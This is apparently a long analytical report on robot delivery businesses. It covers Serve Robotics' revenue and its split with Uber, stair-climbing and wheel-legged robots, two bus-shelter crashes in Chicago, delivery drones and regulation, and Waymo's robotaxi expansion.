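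Brian Read, the chief financial officer, told investors that the margin had improved. The loss did fall from 302% to 271% of revenue, but it grew slightly per available hour.

Each active robot was available for about 12 hours a day, up from eight at the end of 2024. Serve had managed to keep its robots on the street for a full working day, but there was too little paid work to fill those hours.

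### Hospital robots and advertising

The jump in revenue per hour at the start of 2026 coincides with the purchase of Diligent, whose Moxi robots carry supplies inside hospitals. These robots bring in steady income because hospitals sign contracts for several years. Serve includes them in its 2026 revenue and hours but does not publish separate figures for them. On the August earnings call, the analyst Michael Latimore asked whether Diligent was still on course for about $7 million in the year (Serve Robotics, 2026). Read answered that Diligent's strength would continue but declined to give separate figures for it.

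If the $7 million figure is right, hospitals brought in about $1.75 million in the second quarter, more than half of Serve's revenue, and pavement robots and software brought in the other $1.5 million. For the whole year, that would leave only $2–3 million of the August forecast for pavement robots and software. They brought in $2.7 million in 2025, when Serve had an average of 273 active robots.

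Advertising accounts for part of what remains. Companies pay to wrap the robots in their own designs, and this made up nearly half of food-delivery revenue in the quarter. If the whole $1.5 million was food-delivery revenue, which is a generous assumption, delivery fees came to about $750,000, or 84 cents per available hour. Excluding the hospital robots' hours would raise that figure slightly. At a fee of $5, which is a guess, the robots made 150,000 deliveries in three months, or about two a day for each active robot. A lower fee would imply more deliveries. Starship's published totals gave a similarly low figure for its whole fleet.

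Advertisers pay for people to see the robots, so a robot can earn money while it waits for an order. This helps Serve's finances but makes revenue per hour a poor measure of how much delivering the robots do. Axios' *Serve Robotics plots new strategy after breakup with Uber Eats* (2026) describes the next step, a product that lets brands turn robots into AI characters that passers-by can talk to. The first is Chomp, a robot wrapped as a hamburger. It is unclear how long advertisers will keep paying once robots are a familiar sight.

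### How many more orders would cover the cost

Serve needed another $9.84 per available hour in the second quarter to cover its cost of revenue. How many extra orders that would take depends on what Serve keeps from each one after paying for electricity, wear, remote help and refunds. Serve does not disclose that amount, so the table below uses three possible values. The calculations hold all other costs per available hour constant, along with advertising and hospital income, and assume each active robot remains available for 12.4 hours a day. The last column repeats the calculation with the cost per available hour cut in half.

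| Serve keeps, per extra order | Extra orders per available hour | Extra orders per robot per day | Extra orders per robot per day at half the hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 2.5 | 30 | 10 |
| $6 | 1.6 | 20 | 6 |
| $9 | 1.1 | 14 | 4 |

Even the most favourable of these values requires 14 more orders a day from every robot. Avride's robots at Ohio State University, on a campus full of students, typically make 12 deliveries a day. At $4, each robot would have to complete an extra order every 24 minutes, all day, including the slow mid-afternoon. A robot that travels at walking pace and waits for the kitchen and then for the customer probably cannot do that.

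Closing the gap through orders alone would therefore be expensive. If Serve also halved its hourly cost, it would need only four to ten extra orders a day, which a good location might supply. It could get part of the way to that lower cost by having each remote helper watch more robots, or by sending out fewer robots in quiet hours. But costs did not fall with hours in the second quarter, so sending out fewer robots would save little unless Serve also closed depots or cut staff.

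Serve would be far from a profit even if it covered its cost of revenue. Its operating expenses, which include $20.3 million for research and development, came to $57.3 million in the quarter. Including those expenses, it lost $74 for every available hour. No realistic number of orders could cover that loss with 800 active robots, so Serve's plan only makes sense if the research supports a much larger fleet later. It had $240 million in cash and securities at the end of June to fund it in the meantime.

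### The split with Uber

Uber's deliveries through Serve grew for 17 quarters in a row, from early 2022 to early 2026, and then fell. Kashani told investors that the cause was lower-than-expected utilisation. He said that demand from customers and restaurants had held steady and the robots were performing better, so he blamed changes in how the two companies worked together.

Kashani gave few details, citing the partner's confidentiality, but he named the kinds of decisions in dispute. When an app uses both robots and human couriers, someone has to decide which orders go to which, how many robots wait in each district, and who may change those rules. Kashani said Serve and Uber "were not perfectly aligned". They also differed over how to connect restaurants to the robots.

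Uber complained that Serve became unreliable when it expanded into new cities, according to 張, who cites the financial site TipRanks. Serve replied that Uber did not always show customers an accurate arrival time, so the robots could not meet the times customers expected.

Both complaints could be true of the same delivery. Suppose a robot needs 35 minutes for a trip that a courier on a scooter makes in 25. If the app's estimate is 25 minutes, the robot will be late every time, however well it drives. Raising the estimate to 35 would end the complaints about lateness, but some customers would order from somewhere quicker.

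Serve's best evidence on reliability is the 99.8% completion rate it reported in March, or one failure in 500 deliveries. That is high for a pavement robot, but it does not answer Uber, because a completed delivery can still be late. The rate is also an average for the whole fleet, and Serve had operated mostly in Los Angeles before it expanded from one city to 20 in about a year. Good results in the old places could hide worse ones in the new, which would be a failure of transfer. One of Serve's robots crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, which the company entered only in 2025.

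The timing of the drop in deliveries through Uber counts somewhat against the simple explanation that the robots failed in new cities. Serve reached Chicago in the third quarter of 2025, and its deliveries through Uber kept rising over the next two quarters, which included the robots' first winter there. Deliveries fell in spring, when pavements are easier for robots. But Uber may have taken several months to react to a bad winter.

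An app's incentives may matter more than either company suggests. If Uber pays Serve for each delivery, as it pays couriers, Serve alone bears the $13.46 an hour that an idle robot costs. Uber then has little reason to save the short, easy trips for robots, particularly if human couriers want them too. Read described some of Serve's sales channels as "low margin, low control", and Kashani said he did not want the company caught in the "wake turbulence" of bigger partners.

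Uber sold its entire stake between April and June and disclosed the sale on 7 August, the day after Serve's call. According to 張, a person familiar with the matter said Serve learned of the sale only from the public filing. The American Bazaar's *Uber sells entire stake in Serve Robotics, citing ‘different goals’* (2026) gives Uber's reason in its title. The stake was worth about $17.5 million at the end of March, a trivial sum for Uber, which had been reducing its holding for at least a year. Uber therefore began selling while deliveries were still growing, so the sale is weak evidence about what went wrong in the spring. An Uber executive also left Serve's board during the quarter.

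The two sides even disagree about who left. Carscoops' *Grubhub And DoorDash Are Taking The Delivery Robots Uber Didn't Want* (2026) describes Uber as the one that left. Kashani presented the likely end of the contract, which runs until early 2027, as Serve's decision and said he would reconsider if the working arrangements improved.

### DoorDash, Grubhub and the restaurants that robots cannot serve

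The closest comparison is with DoorDash. Serve's revenue from DoorDash rose by nearly 50% between the first and second quarters, while its deliveries for Uber were falling. Kashani said that Serve's business with DoorDash grew another 50% between June and July. Because the same fleet and software served both apps, the difference supports Serve's claim that the working arrangements mattered.

This support is limited. DoorDash signed up only in autumn 2025, so its growth started from a small base, and Serve has not said how small. The growth may also have come from districts where the robots already worked well, which would not address Uber's complaint about new cities. Nor did it make up for the loss, since Read said that total delivery revenue "declined meaningfully". If DoorDash had supplied a fifth of that revenue in the first quarter and Uber the rest, DoorDash's growth would have added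 a tenth to the total, so Uber's part would have had to shrink by more than an eighth for the total to fall.

On 17 August Serve announced that a third app, Grubhub, would offer its robots in Chicago, Los Angeles and Alexandria, Virginia, and that DoorDash would add San Jose and Washington. In Washington, Serve planned to use "micro depots" in existing car parks, which cost less than building new hubs. That should reduce the fixed cost per hour, at least in new markets.

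Grubhub is a much smaller partner than Uber. By Serve's count, Uber Eats and DoorDash together have more than 80% of the market, so Grubhub must have less than a fifth. CFi.CN's *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (2026) reports that the Grubhub deal covers nearly 200 restaurants in Los Angeles, where Serve has 500 robots, and 100 in Chicago. If each Los Angeles restaurant gave the robots ten Grubhub orders a day, a good deal of business for a small restaurant, each robot would get about four a day.

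Serve also announced Beacon, a small countertop device for restaurants whose systems are not set up to hand an order to a robot. By Serve's own analysis, this problem keeps almost two thirds of the delivery orders in its areas from going by robot. The restaurant may have an old till, a poor internet connection or no link to a delivery app. Beacon has its own mobile connection and needs only a power socket. The Kiwibot pilots of 2022 ran into the same problem because some of the shops had no website.

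If Serve is right about the two thirds, and every restaurant took the device, the number of orders open to robots could nearly triple. The obstacle it would remove is the largest for which any of the delivery companies has given a figure. But Serve has a remedy to sell, and its figure counts orders that robots could carry, whether or not they would get them. Uber still decides who delivers an order placed on Uber Eats. Beacon lets a restaurant bypass the apps and deal with Serve directly, but then somebody has to bring in the customers. When Latimore asked how Serve would reach them, Kashani talked about Beacon and other products but did not say how.

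Serve is also looking for work beyond restaurants and has begun carrying laundry for a company called NoScrubs. This could keep its robots busy when few people order food, and their slow speed matters less because laundry doesn't get cold.

Revenue fell further in the third quarter, to $2.83 million, about 13% below the second quarter, and the company lost 68 cents a share, Sanders reports. If the robots were available for as many hours a day as before, revenue was about $3.14 for each hour a robot was available. The Grubhub service was at most six weeks old when the quarter ended, so this figure is little evidence of how that deal will perform. DoorDash's growth was again too small to offset the decline elsewhere.

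Serve's revenue for the first nine months was about $9.05 million, already just inside the full-year range it forecast in August. A fourth quarter like the third would bring the year to nearly $12 million, less than half of the $26 million it expected in March.

On 3 December Serve announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia based on Nvidia's Drive platform for self-driving vehicles. Scott (2026) notes in the Foreign Policy Journal that Serve's shares had lost almost half their value in three months. Better driving software might cut the number of people needed to watch the robots, and it would help with Uber's complaint if that was justified, but it would not help restaurants that have no way to call a robot.

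### Coco and its remote drivers

Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company founded in 2020, started with human pilots who steered its robots over a video link, whereas Serve put software in charge early and used people as a backup. The pilots let Coco start delivering before its software was good enough to drive alone, and collect driving data from paid trips. Coco has since handed more of the driving to software while keeping people on call.

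The two approaches have different costs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pilot costs $15 an hour and steers one robot at a time. A half-hour trip then costs $7.50 in labour, more than many customers would pay for the whole delivery. But the pilot can switch to another robot as soon as a trip ends, so a robot waiting for an order costs almost nothing in wages. If software drives and one person watches five robots, the same trip costs $1.50 in labour, but the company must also pay for the software and for sensors on every robot, busy or not.

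Remote steering is thus cheaper than autonomy when orders are scarce, but not when they are plentiful. Serve built for plentiful orders and did not get them. Coco steers its robots remotely, so its labour bill grows with every delivery until software takes over most of the work. Its prospects therefore depend more on how many robots each person can handle than on how many robots it owns.

Serve needs remote help too. In 2025 it bought Phantom Auto, whose technology lets a person control a vehicle from a distance with little delay. The companies differ only in how much remote help they need, and that difference will probably shrink as Coco's software improves.

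Like Serve, Coco depends on the apps for orders. It has delivered for Uber Eats and DoorDash in the United States, and for Wolt, which DoorDash owns, in Helsinki. In 2026 it made a deal with Deliveroo, one of Britain's main food delivery apps, which DoorDash had bought the year before. Coco could therefore enter a new country through a group it already worked with, which may spare it some of the arguments over order allocation and arrival times that Serve had with Uber.

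The deal does not guarantee that the robots will stay, as Starship's short run in Sheffield showed. Deliveroo can provide Coco with restaurants and customers, but the robots also need wide pavements and residents who will leave them alone, which Deliveroo can't provide.

### Robots, orders or coordination

Serve in effect tested whether the number of robots was the binding constraint by increasing its fleet to 2,000. Revenue per available hour fell sharply, and more than half the robots were inactive. Adding more would mostly have raised costs.

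A shortage of orders is also an unlikely explanation. Serve works in some of the largest food delivery markets in the country. Even by its own estimate, its robots could carry only about a third of the orders placed around them, but human couriers carried many of those as well.

The remaining explanation is coordination, meaning the rules by which apps assign orders, the arrival times they promise and the equipment in restaurant kitchens. The best evidence for it is that DoorDash's orders rose while Uber's fell, even though the same fleet served both apps. The best evidence against it is Uber's complaint that the robots were less reliable in new cities. If that is true, Uber's way of assigning orders was a sensible response, and the dispute Serve blames on coordination was partly a problem with the robots. Completion and punctuality figures for each city would settle the question, but neither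 company has published them.

On present evidence, coordination was the binding constraint on how much Serve's robots were used in 2026, but it was not the only reason the business was unprofitable. At $13.46 an hour, even robots with a steady flow of orders would have lost money unless they were as busy as those on the best campuses. Serve's inactive robots were therefore surplus machines that cost too much to run, not an overhang.

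Uber's complaint about reliability will be easier to judge after its contract expires in early 2027. The complaint will look weak if DoorDash and Grubhub then keep the robots busy in Chicago and the other new cities, but right if the robots are busy only in Los Angeles.

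## Stairs, glass and doors: the edge cases of delivery

Serve's robots cannot climb stairs, but they complete nearly all of their deliveries because the customer comes out to the kerb to collect the food. DoorDash's own robot, Dot, which has worked in Arizona since late 2025, fits through a doorframe but cannot climb stairs either, according to PYMNTS's *Physical AI's Biggest Challenge Is the Last 50 Feet*. A human courier usually carries the bag to the front door of a house, and often up to a flat.

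### From the kerb to the flat

Suppose a van brings a parcel for a third-floor flat on a snowy afternoon. A robot first has to cross the pavement among dog walkers, children on bicycles and rubbish bins. Boston Dynamics' *Bridging the Porch Gap*, an account of the company's delivery tests, adds ice, lawn sprinklers and flower beds the robot must not trample. There may be a gate, which a robot without an arm cannot open. The main entrance is up a few steps and locked, so somebody has to answer the intercom or give the operator a code. Inside, the robot has to take a lift, or climb three floors if there is none, and then find the right flat.

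These problems were already known when Amazon launched its delivery robot, Scout. Dobush (2019), writing in Fortune, relayed Wired's objections that the robot has no hands to open a gate, cannot climb steps, and cannot leave a parcel at an empty house if the customer has to type in a PIN.

Some of these problems can be solved where building owners cooperate. Self-driving wheelchairs at Narita Airport in Japan change floors through a link to the lifts, while research robots that operate a lift by themselves take at least five times as long as a person, according to Epoch AI's survey of robot tasks. An ordinary block of flats has no such link, and its owner has little reason to pay for one until many residents use robot delivery.

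Most of these obstacles are too common to be edge cases in the strict sense. A company can leave a rare difficulty to a remote helper, but not one that occurs at every second address.

Steps and shared entrances limit how many homes a wheeled robot can reach. About a quarter of American homes are in buildings with two or more units, and nearly half of the people in the European Union live in flats. How many homes have steps varies from street to street, so the estimate below assumes that 40% of houses have a step-free path to the door, 90% of houses have no closed gate, and 10% of flats have their own step-free door on to the street. The table shows how many addresses in 100 a robot could reach under these assumptions.

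| What the robot can do | A quarter of homes are flats | 70% of homes are flats |
|---|---|---|
| Roll on flat ground | 30 | 18 |
| Also climb steps | 70 | 34 |
| Also get into and around buildings | 93 | 97 |

The result is sensitive to the first assumption. If only 20% of houses had a step-free path, a wheeled robot would reach 16 addresses in the first column instead of 30, and if 60% did, it would reach 43. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Climbing more than doubles a robot's reach in a suburb, but in a city of flats the robot still can't get to most doors until someone lets it in. People who order takeaways probably live in flats more often than average, which would lower the wheeled robot's share of meals further.

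### How a robot climbs a step

To climb a step, a wheel has to pivot over the step's edge. A horizontal push at the axle turns it over the edge, while the weight on the wheel holds it down. For a rigid wheel of radius *r* and a step of height *h*, the push must be at least √(*h*(2*r* − *h*)) / (*r* − *h*) times the weight on the wheel. A wheel with a 12 cm radius needs a push of about 0.9 times the weight to climb a 3 cm lip, and 1.7 times to climb a 6 cm lip. No horizontal push at the axle can lift it over a 12 cm step, because the push then points straight at the edge.

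A stair is usually about 18 cm high. To climb it with a push no greater than the robot's weight, a wheel would need a radius of about 61 cm, which is far too big for a pavement robot. Soft tyres and a motor in the wheel help a little, but the front wheels reach the second step before the rear wheels have cleared the first, and the robot and its cargo tilt by about 30 degrees.

Legs avoid the problem by lifting the foot over the edge and setting it down on the flat part of the next step. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), a review, explains that legs also work as suspension and need only a small area to stand on. But a legged robot has to balance constantly.

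Wheel-legged robots have a powered wheel at the end of each leg, so they can roll on flat ground and step when they have to. *ATRos* (2025) tested such a robot on outdoor steps 13 cm high. The robot rolled down on its wheels, which saves energy, and used both wheels and legs to climb up. It could also climb the steps backwards.

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score, usually in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Blind Stair Climbing with Legged and Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) trained robots to climb stairs without seeing them. The training software used the exact shape of the simulated terrain, which a real robot would not have, and the robots learned a reflex for stepping up. An on-off switch selected the stair behaviour, so the same software could also handle ordinary ground. A two-legged robot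 that balances on wheels climbed real steps 15 cm high.

A robot that can climb stairs also needs a route planner that accounts for this ability and for how fast the robot can safely move. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) notes that ordinary planners often ignore both. A planner that treats every step as a wall will send a stair-climbing robot on the same detour as a wheeled one.

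### What legs cost

Legged robots generally carry less than wheeled ones and use energy less efficiently, according to *LEVA* (2025), which describes a wheel-legged vehicle for heavy loads. Boston Dynamics' product page for its four-legged robot, *Spot*, gives a top speed of 1.6 metres per second (just under 6 km/h) and a maximum load of 14 kg. The battery lasts about 90 minutes and takes an hour to recharge, while Epoch AI puts the battery life of wheeled robots at 10–20 hours. However, Spot can climb a 30 cm step, which is more than almost any front door requires.

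Spot costs roughly $75,000, PYMNTS reports, nearly four times what Serve seems to have spent on each of its pavement robots.

Adding wheels to the legs recovers some of the loss. Rivr, a Swiss company that builds wheel-legged delivery robots, gives their top speed as 15 km/h. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon acquires last-mile delivery robot startup Rivr* (2026) lists the company's second model, the Rivr Two, at 14 km/h with a load of more than 27 kg. That is more than twice Spot's speed and about twice its load.

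Battery life matters less if the robot rides in a van and works only from the kerb to the door. The driver can handle the difficult addresses, so the robot can be useful without getting through every gate and lobby.

### From one climb to a daily round

Boston Dynamics could deploy Spot's ability to climb long before its ability to deliver. In 2017 the company's founder, Marc Raibert, said it had been taking Spot to employees' homes to see whether the robot could get in, and was "about 70 per cent of the way", according to Live Science's *Mail Dog* (2017). Nine years later Boston Dynamics still calls Spot's delivery work a demo. In the meantime more than 1,500 Spots have gone to customers, where they have mostly done highly repeatable work such as inspection rounds at industrial sites.

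In the July 2026 video, a driver loads two boxes on to a conveyor belt on Spot's back, and the robot walks up to two houses and rotates the belt to set the boxes down (Popa, 2026, *Boston Dynamics is testing Spot as a package delivery robot*). The company has also delivered a carton of eggs to show that Spot sets packages down gently. At first, a driver may steer the robot to each new address. Spot can then save the route and repeat it alone, which is how customers set up its inspection rounds. Each new address would take some of the driver's time, and an old one might too if the customer moves the bins.

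The next goal is a pilot in which Spot and a driver together deliver 200 packages a day, five days a week. Paige Miller, a product manager for Spot, expects the robot to be able to carry at least 60% of an average van's packages, and the van to take one more package for every three that Spot delivers. If Spot delivers 120 of a van's 200 packages, the van could take 40 more.

Assuming the robot lasts three years of 250 working days each, its $75,000 cost comes to $100 a day, or $2.50 for each of the 40 extra packages a day, before repairs and remote help. If a person earning $20 an hour has to walk beside it for an eight-hour shift, that adds $160 a day, or $4 per extra package. Removing the escort would save more than getting the robot for free.

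Rivr has moved closer to ordinary service in small steps. It began as Swiss-Mile, a spin-off from the university ETH Zurich, where its founders had put wheels on a legged robot. In early 2025 it ran a short trial in central England with the parcel company Evri. In May it started another in Austin, Texas, with the delivery company Veho. FreightWaves' *Bezos-backed robotics firm teams with Veho on e-commerce delivery* describes the Austin trial as using one robot for two weeks, with a Rivr employee alongside. The robot was to carry parcels to the doorstep while the driver made another delivery, and to send the customer a photograph.

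Veho said the robot would have the capacity to deliver 200 packages a day. On its weekday route in Zurich, Rivr's robot was making 10 deliveries an hour. At that pace, it would deliver 80 packages in an eight-hour day and need 20 hours to deliver 200. The robot may do better in an American suburb than in Zurich, but the gap shows that a robot's stated capacity can be far higher than the number of packages it delivers in a day.

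Amazon bought Rivr. Rivr's chief executive announced the sale on 19 March 2026 and an Amazon spokesperson commented on it, according to *Amazon acquires robotic doorstep delivery provider RIVR* (Wessling, 2026). Neither side gave a price. Amazon had already invested in Rivr through its industrial innovation fund, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had co-led an earlier funding round.

By mid-November people in Austin had seen a blue robot with Amazon's logo climbing into the back of a delivery van. Amazon confirmed the test on 7 December, after the news site GeekWire asked about a video. *아마존, 네 다리 바퀴 로봇이 오스틴 가정 현관까지 택배 나른다* (송태섭, 2026) relays GeekWire's account. A safety worker always accompanies the robot, the driver remains responsible for each delivery, and customers can opt out. One witness filmed a person steering the robot with a controller. The robot went up the driveway, then tried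 again through the yard and over a tree root.

Amazon says the test is at an early stage. It has not said how many robots it is using, and it is unclear how they would cope with rain or snow (Blake, 2026, *Amazon Is Testing Robots That Deliver Packages to Your Door*). For now the robot needs an escort, as Scout did, although it can reach doors that Scout could not.

A university project in Barcelona began earlier and has moved more slowly. The Polytechnic University of Catalonia and its partner CARNET started work on their delivery vehicle in 2018. Freethink's *Solving the last mile problem with robotic delivery vehicles* reports that it can travel at up to 20 km/h and climb steps up to 20 cm high, enough for a normal stair. The partners presented the prototype in December 2021 and planned pilots in Spain, Germany and Hungary, according to CIT UPC's *UPC and CARNET create a prototype of an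 autonomous vehicle* (2022).

EIT's *Logismile, the delivery driver of the future* reports that the robot, Ona, had a street test near Barcelona on 10 June 2022. It ran in the Hungarian city of Debrecen that November. The engineers' analysis of the trials focused on whether Ona located itself correctly, since an error in its position spoils every later decision. In June 2026, a trade conference programme, Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *From pilot to streets* (2026), still presented Ona in terms of its pilots, which now included Andorra.

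None of the three has published a completion rate for unescorted deliveries up steps, which a carrier would need before ordering a hundred robots.

### Two bus shelters in Chicago

Clean glass is a better example of an edge case. On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town district. Two days later, a Coco robot hit a bus shelter in Lincoln Park. Nobody was hurt in either crash.

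Kashani said Serve's robots rely on three kinds of sensor and several cameras so that the others catch what one misses. He compared this to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up. In West Town all three sensors missed the glass, and the robot's video showed how hard the glass was to see.

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania explained why in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). Dirty glass is easier for a robot to detect than clean glass, and Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering, said that shelters collect dirt and snow over the winter, which a rainstorm can wash off. He suspected that the light and the reflection off the glass had changed, but said the exact cause was hard to know. It was cloudy and about 2°C at both crashes.

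Clean glass is harder for a robot to detect than dirty glass. A laser scanner measures distance by timing the light that returns from an object. Clean glass lets most of the light through and reflects the rest like a mirror, usually away from the scanner, which then records whatever is behind the glass. Dirt scatters some of the light back. Cameras have a similar difficulty because an image of a clean pane mostly shows the street behind it.

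Extra sensors can add less safety than their number suggests, because the same conditions can make them all fail. If each of three sensors missed an object once in 100 times, independently of the others, all three would miss it once in a million. If clean glass under a grey sky defeats all of them, the chance is nearer one in 100. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor, which uses sound. Sound does not pass through the pane, so the robot can detect from even a coarse echo that something is in front of it.

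A remote operator contributed to the second crash. Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, said that dull light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that the operator had then decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. Remote assistance helps most when the person knows something the machine doesn't, but an operator who looks at the street through the robot's cameras may miss the same glass.

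In response, Serve slowed its robots near shelters and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*, changed its perception software and hardware. Coco told its operators never to drive through a shelter. These rules should work for shelters, which stay in place, but they help less with other glass, which a robot delivering to the door would often encounter in shopfronts and the lobbies of newer blocks.

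Hansen added that Coco's robots had covered more than a million miles of deliveries without a similar incident. But with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be five times higher than this record suggests, or far lower.

The crashes may hurt the companies more by putting their permission to operate at risk than through the cost of the glass. Chicago has only about 100 of these robots, and its trial ends in May 2027 unless the city council renews it. Josh Robertson, a North Side resident, had started a petition to pause the trial until the city held a public hearing. He said the outcome would have been very different if a person had been behind the glass. Government Technology reports that two city departments asked the companies what had happened.

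### Going over the ground

Delivery drones avoid the pavement. Wing, which like Waymo belongs to Alphabet, hovers a drone about seven metres above the ground and lowers the package on a line, with a hook that opens when the package lands. The newer drone from Zipline, an American company, stays about 100 metres up and lowers a small pod on a cable. The pod's own fans steer it on to a target about the size of a patio table. Neither drone has to land, so their propellers stay away from children and dogs.

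Wing has delivered by drone for DoorDash in Charlotte, North Carolina, and Zipline has delivered around Dallas and in Pea Ridge, Arkansas. Epoch AI rates these as pilots in small zones, but reports that people in the industry consider drones very reliable because they fly above most obstacles.

In the United States, the basic rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, require the operator to keep the aircraft in sight. A delivery business can't work that way, since each drone would need its own operator within a few hundred metres. Wing and Zipline fly further under air carrier certificates, similar to those of a small airline, and exemptions that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants to each company.

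In August 2025 the FAA proposed standing rules, Part 108, for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The drones would stay below 400 feet (about 120 metres). With the simpler of two approvals, a company could fly up to 100 delivery drones, each weighing no more than 110 lb (50 kg) with its load. Larger fleets would need a fuller certificate. These rules would remove a bottleneck, because companies would no longer have to make a separate case to the regulator for each new area.

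A drone needs somewhere to put the package. Miller, who has a competing robot to sell, said that when companies tried drones, the packages ended up in the middle of the yard. Zipline's steerable pod partly solves this problem, but most residents of a block of flats have no yard. Drones therefore do best in suburbs, where a stair-climbing robot would also do well, and they add little in dense streets where locked lobbies are the main difficulty.

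Weight is a tighter limit. Wing's standard aircraft carries a little over 1 kg and its larger one about twice that, while Zipline's carries about 3.6 kg. These payloads are enough for a meal for two or a box of medicine, but not a week's groceries. The Rivr Two carries more than seven times as much as Zipline's aircraft.

Drone noise around a depot grows with the number of deliveries. If a depot sent out 500 deliveries in a 12-hour day, its neighbours would hear 1,000 take-offs and landings, or one every 43 seconds, although each customer would hear a drone only once. Residents of College Station, Texas, complained about the noise of Amazon's drones in 2024, and *Amazon tests stair-climbing delivery robots in Texas* (Nield, 2026) reports opposition to the drones in Idaho.

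Weather interrupts drones more than vans, because wind, ice and heavy rain can ground them. Sensor errors can also bring them down. In December 2024, two of Amazon's drones fell during test flights in rain in Oregon after their laser sensors misread their height.

### Stairs as a limit or as a price

Customers can deal with stairs by spending a few minutes coming down to the kerb. If they do, wheeled robots are already good enough, and the company only has to make the walk worthwhile. This matters for judging whether there is an overhang, because engineers tend to treat stairs as a technical limit that a better machine will remove.

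The second reading is fairly strong for meals. Suppose going down to the kerb and back takes a customer four minutes, which is worth about $1.33 at $20 an hour. If robot delivery really saves $3–4 an order, as Starship says, the company could give the customer half of the saving, which is more than the customer's time is worth. Many people already walk much further to collect parcels from central pick-up points, as Amazon and others ask them to.

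In a tower with slow lifts, the walk to meet the robot may take ten minutes, which is enough to cancel out the discount. A wheelchair user in a building with a broken lift, or a parent alone with a sleeping baby, may not be able to make the walk, and they are among the people with the most reason to order in. Serve's 99.8% completion rate excludes them, because customers who won't come down can refuse the robot or never place the order.

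Even so, stairs do not seem to be what limits robot meal delivery now. Serve's robots sat idle even though they could already have carried many of the orders around them, and Starship made millions of deliveries without climbing stairs. Giving Serve's robots legs would have made them more expensive, and Uber would still have decided who got the orders.

Parcels are different because the recipient is often at work, the van comes at an unpredictable time, and the driver won't wait for someone to come down. Asking customers to collect their parcels would mean using lockers or making return trips, so the last few steps to the door are a real limit. Amazon also has no shortage of orders, since the parcels are already in the van outside the house.

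The Rivr robot may have shifted Amazon's constraint from stairs to the safety worker who walks beside the robot. If that worker is no longer needed, the robot could spread quickly through the vans even if it takes only the easy addresses. But the driver will be faster on foot if the robot keeps needing a second attempt across the lawn with a person steering it.

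## Waymo: a driverless taxi service grows

Waymo stopped using safety drivers in its Phoenix taxis years ago, while Amazon still sends a safety worker out with its stair-climbing robot. Each of Waymo's cars in California now makes about 20 trips a day, compared with roughly two for a Serve pavement robot. The basic service works, but it is still very small, which is harder to explain.

### From one passenger to 14 cities

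In October 2015 Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo the following year, drove a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin, Texas, with nobody else in the car. The public in Austin could not book such a ride until March 2025. Waymo spent much of the intervening time turning what it had demonstrated into a service it could deploy, mostly in the suburbs of Phoenix, where it opened fully driverless rides to the public in October 2020.

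San Francisco followed in August 2023, when California let both Waymo and Cruise, a competitor that has since shut down, charge for driverless rides there. Waymo opened to everyone in Los Angeles in November 2024 and added Austin and Atlanta in the first half of 2025. It took almost five years to reach its first five metropolitan areas. By September 2026 it had added nine more: Miami, Orlando, Tampa, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Nashville, Denver and San Diego.

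Waymo's service was open in 14 cities once Denver, San Diego and Tampa began admitting riders, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Other counts run from 13 to 15, partly because some treat San José as separate from San Francisco. A city may also be counted as open before everyone there can ride. Waymo first admitted people from a sign-up list of tens of thousands, and opened the app to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa only on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

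In May 2026 Waymo was giving 500,000 rides a week and aimed to reach a million a week by the end of the year, the Miami Herald reported. Lyft, the smaller of the two big American ride-hailing companies, reported 828 million rides for 2024, nearly all of them in the United States. If Uber gives about three times as many rides there as Lyft, Waymo's 26 million a year is less than 1% of the national total. Waymo's share of spending in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix is about 15%, so its low national share comes mostly from places where it has few or no cars.

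### What it takes to open a city

Waymo starts in a new city by mapping its streets. For its planned launch in Germany, it was to spend the first weeks mapping and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The map records lanes, kerbs and traffic signals, so while driving the software mainly has to detect what is moving or has changed. Waymo then removes the specialist drivers, usually carries its own employees first, and opens the service to more riders in stages.

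The cars also need depots where they can be charged and cleaned. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The miles Waymo drove in California last summer, divided among those 2,100 cars, come to about 170 per car per day. If a car covers 2.3 miles on a kilowatt-hour, it needs about 75 kilowatt-hours a day, or an hour and a half on a 50-kilowatt charger. To charge 100 cars during six quiet hours at night, a depot would need 25 such chargers, which together draw as much power as about 1,000 average American homes. Finding a site with that much power near riders can take a long time. Someone also has to clean the cars and look for lost phones, because there is no driver to do it between trips.

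Permits matter most in California, where a company needs approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether, where and under what conditions its driverless cars may operate. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may charge passengers, after reviewing a plan that covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach a person for help, and what happens if someone threatens them. To add territory, the company must return to the DMV, and then to the CPUC if the change materially affects the plan.

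The CPUC's decision letter of 14 August 2026 includes a dated history of Waymo's applications. Those dates and the days when Waymo opened to everyone allow a comparison of Los Angeles with San Diego.

| Stage | Los Angeles (2024) | San Diego (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|
| DMV approval to CPUC approval | 50 days | 266 days |
| CPUC approval to rides for anyone | 256 days | 61 days |
| Total | 306 days | 327 days |

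The part of the process that Waymo controls shrank by three quarters, but the permit took so much longer that the total time barely changed. The longer wait helped shorten Waymo's part, since the company could map, test and find depots in San Diego in the meantime. It also started small there, with dozens of cars in about 50 square miles, according to Herger's table. Two cities are too few to establish a trend, but they do not support the idea that openings are getting faster. The clear change is that Waymo now prepares many cities at once.

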